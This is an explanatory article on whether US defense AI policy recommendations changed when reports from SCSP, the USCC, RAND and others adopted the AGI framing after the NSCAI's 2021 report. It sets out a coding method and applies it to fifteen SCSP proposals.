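# US defense AI reports before and after the AGI framing: did the recommendations change?

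## Which reports are being compared, and what did each group mean by AI?

Since the late 2010s, the US government and the commissions and think tanks that advise it have published many reports on artificial intelligence (AI) and national defense. Reports from 2018 to 2021 treated AI as a set of useful tools, such as software that finds vehicles in drone footage or predicts when an engine part will fail. From 2023, and especially in late 2024 and early 2025, several of the same institutions organised their advice around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most often means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks.

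Readers disagree about what the newer vocabulary of AGI added. AGI, if it is near, may call for measures that nobody needed for image recognition. The authors may also have presented an agenda they already held as a response to AGI, without changing its content. The answer matters for deciding whether the older recommendations still stand, and it depends first on who asked for each report, who wrote it, and what they meant by "AI" or "AGI".

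### The earlier reports, 2018 to 2021

The Department of Defense completed its first AI strategy in 2018 and released a public summary in February 2019. In it, the department's leaders told their own services and offices to adopt AI faster, with a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the work.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 (the yearly law that sets defense policy), Congress required a study of how ready the department was for AI. The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government, to carry it out. Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at RAND delivered *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2019. That same month, Martijn Rasser and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specialises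 in defense, published *The American AI Century*, a blueprint for a national strategy that covered the economy as well as the military. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote the foreword.

Work was by then also vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the 2019 act had created. Its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, is by far the longest of the earlier reports, with 16 chapters and more than 750 pages. The commission's mandate from Congress covered national competitiveness, international cooperation, research investment, workforce and training, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who addressed their conclusions to the President and Congress.

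Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. In Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), the reporter asked whose values the recommendations represented. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a commissioner, replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society organisations, and that he had abstained from developing the recommendations on government's relations with the private sector. Technology executives were also involved in the later reports, so possible conflicts of interest are relevant to both periods.

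### The AGI reports, 2024 and 2025

Two forerunners appeared in the first half of 2024. Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, wrote *Defense in Depth*, an action plan on the dangers of advanced AI and AGI, under a State Department contract. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the US national security establishment would end up involved in building it. Nobody had commissioned the essays, but people in defense policy read them. Staff at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the private body that continued the NSCAI's work, cited Aschenbrenner more than once in their account of AGI later that year.

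The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report every year on relations with China, then took up the idea in its annual report of November 2024. The report contained 32 recommendations, six of them on competition with China in emerging technology, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The commissioners' top recommendation was that Congress fund a crash program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

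In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo on how to win what SCSP regards as an AGI competition with China. It was one of a series addressed to the President. In February Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a short paper to help strategists think through how AGI could affect national security. In March Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

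In this part of the literature, at least, new people taking over cannot explain a change in the advice, because several of the same people were involved in both periods. Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, founded SCSP and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Ylli Bajraktari ran the NSCAI's staff and later SCSP's. Jason Matheny sat on the NSCAI and was president of RAND when Mitre and Predd wrote their paper. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (2024), Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues at SCSP wrote that many on their team had tracked AGI since their early days at the commission. This is their own recollection, written after AGI had become a fashionable topic, but the commission's text partly supports it.

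Although the overlap in people makes the reports easier to compare, their different mandates complicate the comparison. The Pentagon had to cover its own workforce and procedures, RAND's 2019 team had to answer a question set by law, and the NSCAI had to address ethics and data standards regardless of its members' interest in them. Among the AGI reports, only the USCC's had a legal mandate, which concerns China. The other authors chose their own subject and length. When a proposal from the NSCAI's 16 chapters does not appear in SCSP's six pages, its absence is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

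| Date | Report | Who asked for it | Written for | Organising term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (summary February 2019) | Pentagon AI strategy | The department's own leadership | Military services and defense offices | AI |
| December 2019 | RAND, posture for AI | Congress, through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | The Pentagon and Congress | AI |
| December 2019 | CNAS, *The American AI Century* | No government body | Federal policymakers | AI |
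| March 2021 | NSCAI, final report | Congress | The President and Congress | AI |
| November 2024 | USCC, annual report | Congress (yearly duty) | Congress | AGI, for its top recommendation |
| January 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project, memo | No government body | The President | AGI |
| February 2025 | RAND, five hard problems | No government body | Security strategists | AGI |
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | No government body | Governments, chiefly the US | Superintelligence |

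### What "AI" meant to the earlier authors

The Pentagon's strategists defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience and making predictions. Under this definition, a system that does only one such task counts as AI, whether it reads X-rays or schedules truck repairs.

Congress wrote a wider definition into the 2019 act, and the NSCAI reproduced it in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of its final report. It covers any of five things: a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data; a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action; a system designed to think or act like a human; a system designed to act rationally, as a software agent or a robot; and a set of techniques,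 including machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task. A machine "designed to think or act like a human" is not far from AGI. Given this definition and the instruction to consider the future evolution of AI, the commissioners could legally have written a report about AGI, but they chose a different subject.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, focuses on deploying AI. Its chapter on context describes AI as a constellation of technologies and as a "stack" of six elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. The commission ranked talent as the most essential because people create and manage everything else. It warned that employing AI is "a slog even after the science is settled" and expected many of the most important effects to come from existing algorithms, some of them more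 than a decade old. The report's table of current uses ranges from predictive vehicle maintenance to software that monitors cattle for early signs of muscle weakness.

On this view, there is no single thing to be first to. The commissioners wrote in the executive summary of the final report that AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, and that the race for AI supremacy is unlike the race to the moon. Less than four years later, the USCC's commissioners recommended a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). A bomb or a system can be acquired, but it is hard to see what it would mean to acquire a constellation of technologies, and the word "acquiring" may be the clearest sign of how much the subject of the reports had changed.

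### What the earlier authors said about AGI

The Defense Department had already asked about AGI by name. JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, answered in January 2017 with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. It distinguished ordinary AI, which aims at particular tasks, from AGI, which aims at general cognitive ability and at machines that could do anything a human can. JASON saw rapid progress in ordinary AI but no sign of a matching revolution in AGI, and thought AGI's fame among futurists and the public was out of proportion to its results. It advised the department to keep its AGI research modest and to invest substantially in AI that assists people.

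The NSCAI took a similar but slightly more favourable view. In a passage of its January 2021 draft headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", the commissioners wrote that AI had so far shown narrow and deep competence, whereas humans learn without explicit supervision, carry skills from one task to another and reason with a great deal of common sense. They noted that some researchers used "artificial general intelligence" for the goal of getting past narrow expertise, and that specialists disagreed on whether specific breakthroughs would bring human-like ability or systems would gradually become more general. They expected more general AI, if anyone achieved it, to have an enormous economic, social and security impact, but they judged breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still thought that the United States should study, analyse and work toward systems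 with more human-like capabilities.

It is safest to attribute the forecast only to the draft, because the commission kept revising after it posted its drafts for public comment. The January introduction likens the arrival of AI to the early days of electricity, while in the March summary the commissioners wrote that AI is not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity. The section on more general AI kept its heading and opening sentence in the final report, but the commissioners added an acknowledgement that AGI could be dangerous and a request for research on value alignment, meaning methods to make an AI system pursue the aims that people intend.

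The commission considered AGI important if it came, but gave it a few paragraphs out of more than 750 pages. In 2021 the commissioners would probably have said that AGI was too far off to organise the report around. If that was the reason, their choice depended heavily on the forecast, and the AGI reports are roughly what one would expect from similar people who thought AGI would come sooner.

### How the AGI reports define AGI

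The newer reports share the term AGI more than a definition of it. The USCC defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equals a typical person in every domain could meet the first standard but not the second, since the best chemist would still outperform it at chemistry. If Congress funded the program, it would want to know which kind of system it was paying for.

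SCSP instead described AI as progressing in "levels", citing a scale proposed by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The scale rates systems by how general they are and how well they perform against people: "emerging" for performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's, "competent" for better than half of skilled adults, "expert" for better than 90 percent, "virtuoso" for better than 99 percent and "superhuman" for better than everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI, the lowest of these levels. In SCSP's usage, then, AGI of a sort already existed in January 2025, and SCSP expected the next level that year. It offered thin support for this expectation in a memo to a president, citing only a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and an essay by Bajraktari, SCSP's own president.

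Once AGI is treated as a matter of degree, nearly anything that helps AI can count as helping AGI. The memo compared US and Chinese progress on AGI by the number and quality of language models, private AI investment, new AI companies, patents, publications, chips, data centers and electricity. Most of these measures would have worked equally well in a 2019 comparison of AI leadership. The memo also cited, as the high mark of American ambition, a $2 billion program for "third wave" AI with contextual reasoning and common sense, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced in 2018. DARPA had presented the program as AI research, but seven years later the memo described it as a stepping stone to AGI.

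Mitre and Predd at RAND wrote about AI with human-level or even superhuman intelligence across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks, a less demanding standard than the USCC's "all". They treated AGI as plausible enough to prepare for without predicting that it would arrive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state could well have AGI in RAND's sense for some time before it had superintelligence.

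The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) shows that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled in September 2025, when the organisation brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to a roundtable at the US Capitol. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the event. One speaker defined AGI as scalable cognitive labor, equivalent to millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another emphasised its strategic effect, describing advanced systems as "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war. A third meant a system that greatly speeds up AI research itself.

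These definitions of AGI would lead an official to different policies. If AGI is labor, the obvious step is to secure chips and power, whereas the NSCAI held in 2021 that talent was the most essential input. If AGI is a deception machine, intelligence agencies need better ways to check what they are told. If it is automated research, someone has to monitor what happens inside a few companies. The participants broadly agreed that the ambiguity made it harder for policymakers to assess risks and design responses. They preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as run on its own for long periods, automate research or shape military decisions. Altman had said the month before that AGI was "not a super useful term", although his company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

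### What changed in AI systems between 2021 and 2025

In 2021 the NSCAI's commissioners called AI narrow because current systems learned to solve one task and failed to carry the skill over to related problems. The systems also needed large amounts of human-labelled data, and even the most capable lacked what the commissioners called commonsense reasoning. But the commissioners had seen a first hint that these limits might not last. They cited GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as the kind of breakthrough few would have predicted five years earlier, and remarked that forecasting AI is difficult.

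Several of those limits had loosened by late 2024. A single chatbot could write, translate, program and answer questions in law or biology, and millions of people had been able to try one since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Maykish and colleagues wrote that labelling had been a barrier for machine learning in 2021 and that AI systems could now do it themselves. Some models could take in more than a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for one of Google's to learn a new language from material in the prompt. On reasoning, they cited OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was given extra computing time to work through a problem in steps before answering, and its accuracy on mathematics, logic and programming rose. Developers were also building agents, systems that plan a task and use software tools to finish it with little human help.

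The SCSP team named three trends that they expected to lead to AGI. They gave the most space to new abilities, such as reasoning, planning and memory, that developers could combine with one another and with language models. They also expected leaps in the technologies AI depends on, including chips, networks and energy. The third trend was scaling, the observation that language models had kept improving as companies trained them with more computing power and data. If scaling held, further progress from it would depend on money, chips and electricity, which planners can at least estimate. Models then in training cost about $1 billion, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected the next ones to cost more than $10 billion. Altman said that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025, and Amodei suggested 2026 or 2027. The SCSP team allowed that scaling might "break" if energy, data or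 money ran short, but they expected language models to remain useful even then as the way people work with other AI systems.

Forecasts of AGI deserve some suspicion when they come from people who are using them to raise billions of dollars. Participants convened by the Federation of American Scientists were wary for another reason, because AGI forecasts have a long record of being wrong. Several also observed that experts' dates had kept moving closer as systems improved. Even the sceptics the organisation cites mostly spoke of ten to twenty years, well short of the open-ended "decades" of 2021. Other participants still thought the concept too incoherent, or the prospect too distant, to deserve sustained attention. Expectations also shifted outside Washington. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that when the European Union negotiated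 its current budget, officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that they now expected it in 2026.

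## How can a changed recommendation be told from a relabelled one?

Forecasts of AGI changed a lot between 2021 and 2025, but a new forecast need not lead to new advice. Someone who wanted more government spending on chips in 2020 could want the same spending in 2025 and give AGI as the reason. If the AGI reports relabelled earlier recommendations in this way, their proposals should have the same actors, actions and approximate costs as the earlier ones, and differ only in their justification.

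Authors may instead have enlarged what they already wanted, keeping familiar proposals but with bigger budgets, earlier deadlines or wider scope. Or the advice may really have changed, because they thought AGI called for different goals or for policy instruments that nobody had proposed for ordinary AI. In that case, some proposals should have no precedent, and some may contradict what the same institutions used to recommend. A single report can contain all of these, so a reader has to compare the proposals one at a time.

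### Peter Hall's three orders of change

In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), the political scientist Peter Hall developed a widely used way of grading policy changes. He divided a policy into a goal, an instrument for reaching it, and a setting for that instrument. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the elderly, the instrument might be a pension and the setting would be the size of the payment. Hall used these three parts to sort changes in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989.

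A first-order change alters only the setting of a policy. British governments made one whenever they adjusted the minimum lending rate. Suppose Congress funds university AI research to keep the United States ahead of China. Doubling the grants would be a first-order change.

In a second-order change, the government keeps its goal but adopts a different instrument, as Britain did in 1976 when it began to control public spending with cash limits. Congress would make the same kind of change if it still wanted to stay ahead of China but switched from research grants to export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods such as advanced chips abroad.

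In a third-order change, the settings, the instruments and the ranking of goals all change. Hall's example was Britain's move from Keynesian to monetarist economics. Congress would make such a change if it decided that keeping AI under human control mattered more than being ahead of China, and replaced the grants with a limit on the computing power a company may use to train a model.

On this scale, pure relabelling counts as no change, and most enlargement is first-order change. The scale also makes some dramatic proposals look less radical. A crash program to build AGI, for example, would be a very large new instrument, but only a second-order change if its purpose were still to stay ahead of China.

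There is some reason not to dismiss new vocabulary, though. Hall thought that policymakers work within a framework of ideas, which he called a policy paradigm, and that it is embedded in the terms they use with one another. People who start to say "AGI" may be starting to see a different problem before their proposals reflect it. Hall also thought that smaller changes do not automatically add up to a third-order one, and that a shift in who has authority over the policy is likely to come first. The two groups of reports have authors in common, which suggests that no such shift took place among the people writing them.

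Hall studied policies that governments had adopted, whereas the defense reports only make recommendations. An author can easily announce a new goal, so a third-order change in a report is weaker evidence of a real change than one in a budget.

### Why old proposals attach themselves to new problems

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) argued that people in organisations often don't notice a problem and then look for a solution. Instead, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a decision arrive more or less independently. They drew on studies of universities, where goals are vague, people do not fully understand how the place works, and the participants keep changing. Each occasion for a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them. They described a computer, for example,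 as "an answer actively looking for a question", not just something a firm discovers when it needs help with the payroll.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, adapted the model to the US federal government in a 1984 book. Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that policymakers' attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, while a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. A "policy window" opens for a short time when attention to a problem, a feasible solution and a political motive to act coincide. By then it is too late to invent a solution, so the people who succeed already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon called them policy entrepreneurs.

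The release of ChatGPT and the new forecasts of AGI may well have opened such a window. Someone who had argued for years for more visas for foreign engineers would have quickly seen AGI as another reason to grant them, since building it takes engineers. Kingdon, in the book extracts in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, observes that people promote solutions partly out of self-interest, to keep their jobs or expand their units.

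Kingdon also compared the ideas that circulate among specialists to molecules in a "primeval soup", where change comes more from recombining old elements than from adding new ones. If he was right, most proposals in any set of policy reports will be old, even when the authors sincerely believe that the problem is new. Finding many familiar proposals in the AGI reports is therefore weak evidence of opportunism. An old proposal may also suit AGI, just as the computer in the example may do the payroll well.

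These models explain why relabelling is likely, but they give little help in identifying a case of it. Cairney complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's ideas superficially, and the metaphor is flexible enough that almost any proposal can look, in hindsight, like a solution that existed before the problem it was attached to. To identify relabelling, one has to compare what the proposals would have people do.

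### Six codes for what happened to a proposal

Béland and Powell, in an article on social policy, cite Martin Seeleib-Kaiser's point that any analysis of change needs a time frame and a set of categories for judging whether a change is significant. The time frame here runs from the 2018–2021 reports to the 2023–2025 reports and their follow-ups. Six categories, or codes, cover what can happen to a proposal between the two periods.

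| Code | What the later authors did | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Repeated the proposal at about the same size, whatever reason they gave | 500 AI scholarships in 2020; 500 in 2025, "to prepare for AGI" |
| Enlarged | Repeated it with more money, wider scope or a tighter deadline | 500 scholarships become 5,000 |
| Redirected | Used the same kind of measure for a different target or task | An office that tested drone software for errors now tests chatbots for help with bioweapons |
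| Reversed | Recommended the opposite | "Publish military AI research" becomes "classify it" |
| New | Made a proposal with no earlier counterpart | A power to shut down data centers in an emergency |
| Not repeated | Made no proposal matching the earlier one | An ethics course for officers, which no later report mentions |

"Kept" and "redirected" are the hardest categories to tell apart, because a change of purpose can look like a change of reason. The best guide is whether anyone would do different work. If the scholarship students would take the same courses as before, the proposal is kept, even if its stated purpose is now AGI. The testing office in the table would need different tests and probably different staff, so its proposal is redirected. A proposal is "reversed" only if a later report explicitly recommends the opposite, and "not repeated" if later reports don't mention it.

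### The substitution test

A quick check on a single proposal is to replace "AGI" with "AI" and ask whether it still makes sense and is still justified. Suppose a report recommends faster permits for power plants so that the United States can reach AGI first. With "AI" in place of "AGI", the proposal still makes sense, and rising demand for ordinary AI might be enough to justify it, so it could have been written without any thought of AGI.

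Suppose a report recommends spending billions of dollars on guards, background checks and shielded rooms to protect the model weights of an AGI. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The proposal still makes sense if "AGI" is replaced with "AI", but nobody would spend that much to protect software that finds trucks in drone footage, so the case for it depends on AGI or something close to it. A plan to "acquire" AGI does not make sense after the same substitution, because AI in general is not a single thing.

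The test can make a changed recommendation look relabelled if the reader considers only its wording and not its scale. A request for $1 billion of data centers and a request for $500 billion both make sense with "AI" in them, but ordinary AI might justify only the first. Taking a slogan too literally can cause the opposite mistake. A program to "acquire AGI" might consist of long-term contracts for chips and electricity, which would make sense for AI in general.

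The substitution also depends on what "AI" and "AGI" mean. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), an analysis of official texts from 2023 to 2025, found that the same concept, such as safety, was tied to different kinds of policy in the European Union, the United States and China. The meaning of "AI" has also changed over time. A reader in 2026 is likely to think of systems that can write software by themselves, and AI in that sense would justify nearly every proposal in the AGI reports. A comparison with the earlier reports therefore has to use "AI" as the Pentagon's strategists meant it in 2018. SCSP's graded definition of AGI poses the opposite problem, because it starts so close to ordinary AI that the substitution changes very little.

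Even when a proposal survives the test, the report's claims about AGI may be sincere. Many such proposals are no-regret steps, worth taking however AI develops. Someone who took AGI seriously but was unsure when it would arrive would have good reason to recommend them.

### Two shares that can point in opposite directions

Once a reader has matched the proposals, they can calculate the share of later proposals that have an earlier precedent and the share of earlier proposals that reappear later. People can reach very different conclusions from the same reports depending on which percentage they quote.

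Suppose that an earlier report has 100 proposals and a later one has 10, and that 8 of the 10 each match a different earlier proposal. Then 80 percent of the later proposals have a precedent, which sounds like relabelling, but only 8 percent of the earlier proposals reappear, which sounds like an abandoned agenda. Both figures are correct, but the second could not exceed 10 percent if each later proposal matched only one earlier proposal, so it mostly reflects the length of the later report.

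Both shares also depend on where one proposal ends and the next begins. If a reader splits one of the two unprecedented proposals into five because it names five agencies, the share with a precedent falls from 80 to 57 percent, even though the report hasn't changed. If the reader instead merges the 100 earlier proposals into 20 broad themes, such as "research funding", more of the later proposals match. In the third row below, nine of them have a precedent instead of eight, and those nine fall under seven of the themes.

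| Way of counting | Later proposals with a precedent | Earlier proposals that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| One new proposal split into five | 8 of 14 (57%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Earlier proposals merged into 20 themes | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

It is therefore important to fix the counting rule before matching anything, and to report both shares. Even then, a simple count gives a crash program the same weight as a training course. Weighting proposals by importance would help, but someone has to choose the weights. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a scoring system for AI policies and acknowledged that different weights would give different scores. The experts they interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. An unweighted count, with a close reading of the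 largest proposals, is probably easier to check.

### How researchers have coded AI policy documents

No published study appears to have coded the earlier defense reports and the AGI reports to compare them. In the nearest work, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded the main and secondary topics, but not the recommendations, of policy papers that 42 organisations, including think tanks, published in 2019 and 2020. *Regulating AI* (2026) did code recommendations, but only those that US state committees on AI had made to reduce its risks.

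Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, come closer to a comparison over time. They read 74 national AI strategies from 2017 to 2025, listed goals, approaches and principles, then reread every strategy to mark each item as present or absent. They saved the passage supporting each item they found so that others could check the decision. Governments agreed widely on general aims, with 71 of the 74 strategies supporting national research and 68 endorsing ethical use of AI. Fewer than 30 strategies called for public consultation or concentrated on legislation and regulation. Strategies with similar language about ethics therefore contained different policies, whereas a relabelled recommendation would keep the same policy in different language.

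Faveri and Bhasin gave no figure for agreement between coders when they described their method. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) is more helpful on this point. Two researchers separately answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each of 36 state documents on AI in schools, and gave the same answer 86.3 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which is:

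(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two figures imply that the researchers would have agreed about 49 percent of the time by chance. After settling their differences, they used a language model to look for mistakes. It flagged 145 of 1,080 answers, and on review the researchers accepted 60 of its corrections, so by their own later judgment about one answer in 18 had still been wrong.

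The six codes require more judgment than a yes-or-no question, so coders would probably agree on them less often. If only one person codes the reports, agreement can't be measured, and small differences between percentages should not carry much weight.

Software that detects copied text would be more consistent. Carvão and colleagues describe a study by Tuan Pham and others at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, who traced how language passed from bill to bill among 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decisions. This method works well when legislators borrow whole clauses. It would miss an old proposal rewritten around AGI, which is the case that matters most here.

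### What else could make the two groups differ

Even accurate coding would not show that the AGI framing caused a difference. AI systems improved greatly between 2021 and 2025, so a 2025 report on ordinary AI would also have differed from the NSCAI's. This improvement is the hardest factor to separate from the framing, because it is also a large part of why people began to write about AGI. The most useful comparison would be with reports from the same years that do not use the AGI framing.

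Rivalry with China can also lead authors to make more ambitious recommendations, whatever they think about AGI. It was already prominent in the NSCAI's work and has since become a standard argument for companies too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the federal government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's reference to a "global AI competition". A proposal for more chips and electricity could therefore come from concern about China or about AGI.

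Changes of administration are less of a problem than they might appear, because each group of reports spans one, from Trump to Biden in January 2021 and back to Trump in January 2025. There is also some evidence that AI policy changes less than the language around it. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) reports Adam Thierer's argument that the Obama and first Trump administrations took a similar "light touch" approach. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that the notable shift early in Trump's second term was in framing, as officials avoided the word "safety" but kept initiatives such as the US AI Safety Institute. That was an early judgment, and the paper predicted that policy would keep evolving. Still, anyone writing for a new president has an obvious reason to use the words that the president's staff prefer.

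Differences in mandate and length, such as those between the NSCAI's report and SCSP's memo, also affect the comparison, mainly by lowering the share of earlier proposals that reappear.

Finally, the result depends on which reports go into each group. Faveri and Bhasin found that only 15 of their 74 strategies listed national security as a goal, but they had excluded strategies for particular sectors, including defense, and suggested that governments may deal with national security in separate documents. Selection could also skew a comparison of the AGI reports, since a reader who chooses only those with the boldest proposals will find more change and less relabelling than one who includes every memo with AGI in its title.

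## What changed when the NSCAI's successor adopted the AGI framing?

Most of the earlier reports differ from the AGI reports in author, mandate and date, so it is hard to tell what effect the AGI framing had. SCSP offers the closest available before-and-after comparison because it grew out of the NSCAI. In the *Cover Letter from the CEO* that introduces SCSP's memo series, Bajraktari described a single line of work that started at the commission in 2018 and continued at SCSP.

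### What the commission asked for in 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the Pentagon to have the foundations for using AI widely by 2025, including shared digital infrastructure, digitally skilled staff and faster purchasing. It also wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by then, with new ways of fighting, performance goals and a design for a joint warfighting network. The commissioners considered a shortage of technical talent the greatest obstacle. They proposed spending $8 billion a year on the Pentagon's own AI research by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics.

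They wanted much more for civilian research. In NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the commissioners asked Congress to double non-defense funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. They set out the steps in NSCAI's *Appendix E*, starting from $2 billion in 2022. The White House had proposed $1.5 billion for 2021, so this was a very steep climb, but the commissioners pointed out that it would only bring AI close to what the government spent on biomedical research. (Actual spending in fiscal 2025 was about $3.3 billion against a target of $16 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.)

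The commissioners argued for the money partly because they worried that a few companies in a few cities were setting the direction of AI research, and that work was crowding into machine learning. They therefore proposed a National AI Research Infrastructure to give researchers outside the leading companies and elite universities cloud computing, test beds and open training data. They also wanted to triple the number of federally funded AI research institutes.

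The goal for chips was to stay at least two generations ahead of China and have several sources of cutting-edge manufacturing in the United States. To achieve this, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* lists a 40 percent refundable tax credit and at least $15 billion in subsidies.

To coordinate this work, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. It explained that the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the president's science office each handled part of technology policy, and that nobody below the president and vice president could settle conflicts between them. The vice president would chair the new council, and a new assistant to the president would run it day to day.

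The commission's staff drafted the executive order, which appears in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action*. They named sixteen members for the council, including seven department heads and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The council would write a National Technology Strategy every year and work with the budget director to align agencies' budgets with it. A separate advisory committee would bring in people from outside government.

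### Fifteen proposals, coded

In its January 2025 memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project made fifteen titled proposals. Three are about organisation, two about money, one about offensive options and nine about protecting AGI from theft or misuse. The count follows SCSP's own titles, so it leaves out the general call for several "moonshot" programs that introduces the list.

The codes in the table are original to this reference, and no second coder has checked them. Six are marked "doubtful" because another careful reader could easily disagree about whether the proposal has a precedent.

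| SCSP's proposal, 2025 | Closest NSCAI proposal, 2021 | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisation** | | | |
| An AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, led by a general | National AI Research Infrastructure | New (doubtful) | Public computing in both cases, but for different users and purposes |
| A six-month AGI steering committee reporting to the president | None | New | The commission wanted a standing council of officials |
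| A small team of technology strategists reporting to the vice president's office | Technology Competitiveness Council | Kept (doubtful) | Same place in government and similar subjects, but much less authority |
| **Money** | | | |
| Funding vehicles for Manhattan-style programs and all non-defense AI | $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research | Enlarged | Wider scope, though SCSP named no sum |
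| A national infrastructure bank offering loans, guarantees and equity | None | New | The commission relied on grants, subsidies and tax credits |
| **Offense** | | | |
| Options for the president to attack hostile AGI systems | None | New | The commission described similar threats but proposed defenses |
| **Protection** | | | |
| A counter-proliferation playbook for AGI | Export controls coordinated with allies | Redirected (doubtful) | Similar tools, but agencies that track weapons would use them |
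| International cooperation on AGI security | Emerging Technology Coalition; Multilateral AI Research Institute | Kept | Joint research, shared practices and common norms in both |
| Export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data | Modernised export controls, including on chipmaking equipment | Redirected | Officials would have to control files more than machines |
| Stronger action against intellectual property theft | Intellectual property policy as a national security priority | Kept | Same concern and same rival |
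| Research security in AGI labs and universities | Risk assessments, threat information and cybersecurity help for research institutions | Kept | Much the same work |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI | National AI Assurance Framework and red teams | Enlarged (doubtful) | From the government's own systems to private developers |
| A national position on open-source models | None | New | The commission expected open tools to spread |
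| Rules for protecting model weights | National AI Assurance Framework | New (doubtful) | The framework dealt with government systems, not companies' models |
| Clear roles for government and companies in AGI development | A "hybrid" of government and private effort | Kept (doubtful) | Both wanted security without stifling innovation |

Of the fifteen proposals, five keep an earlier proposal, two enlarge one, two redirect one and six are new. None reverses an earlier proposal. Nine (60 percent) have a precedent, but only the five that keep an earlier proposal (33 percent) are relabelling in the strict sense.

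The result moves a lot with the doubtful cases:

| Treatment of the doubtful cases | Proposals with a precedent |
|---|---|
| As coded above | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| The four doubtful precedents rejected | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| The two doubtful "new" proposals matched to a precedent | 11 of 15 (73%) |

None of these percentages is reliable on its own, because a reader could defend one-third or nearly three-quarters while quoting the reports accurately. Other decisions change the figure less. Splitting the funding proposal in two, because its Manhattan-style half has no precedent, gives 9 of 16, or 56 percent. Counting the general call for moonshots as a separate, new proposal gives the same figure.

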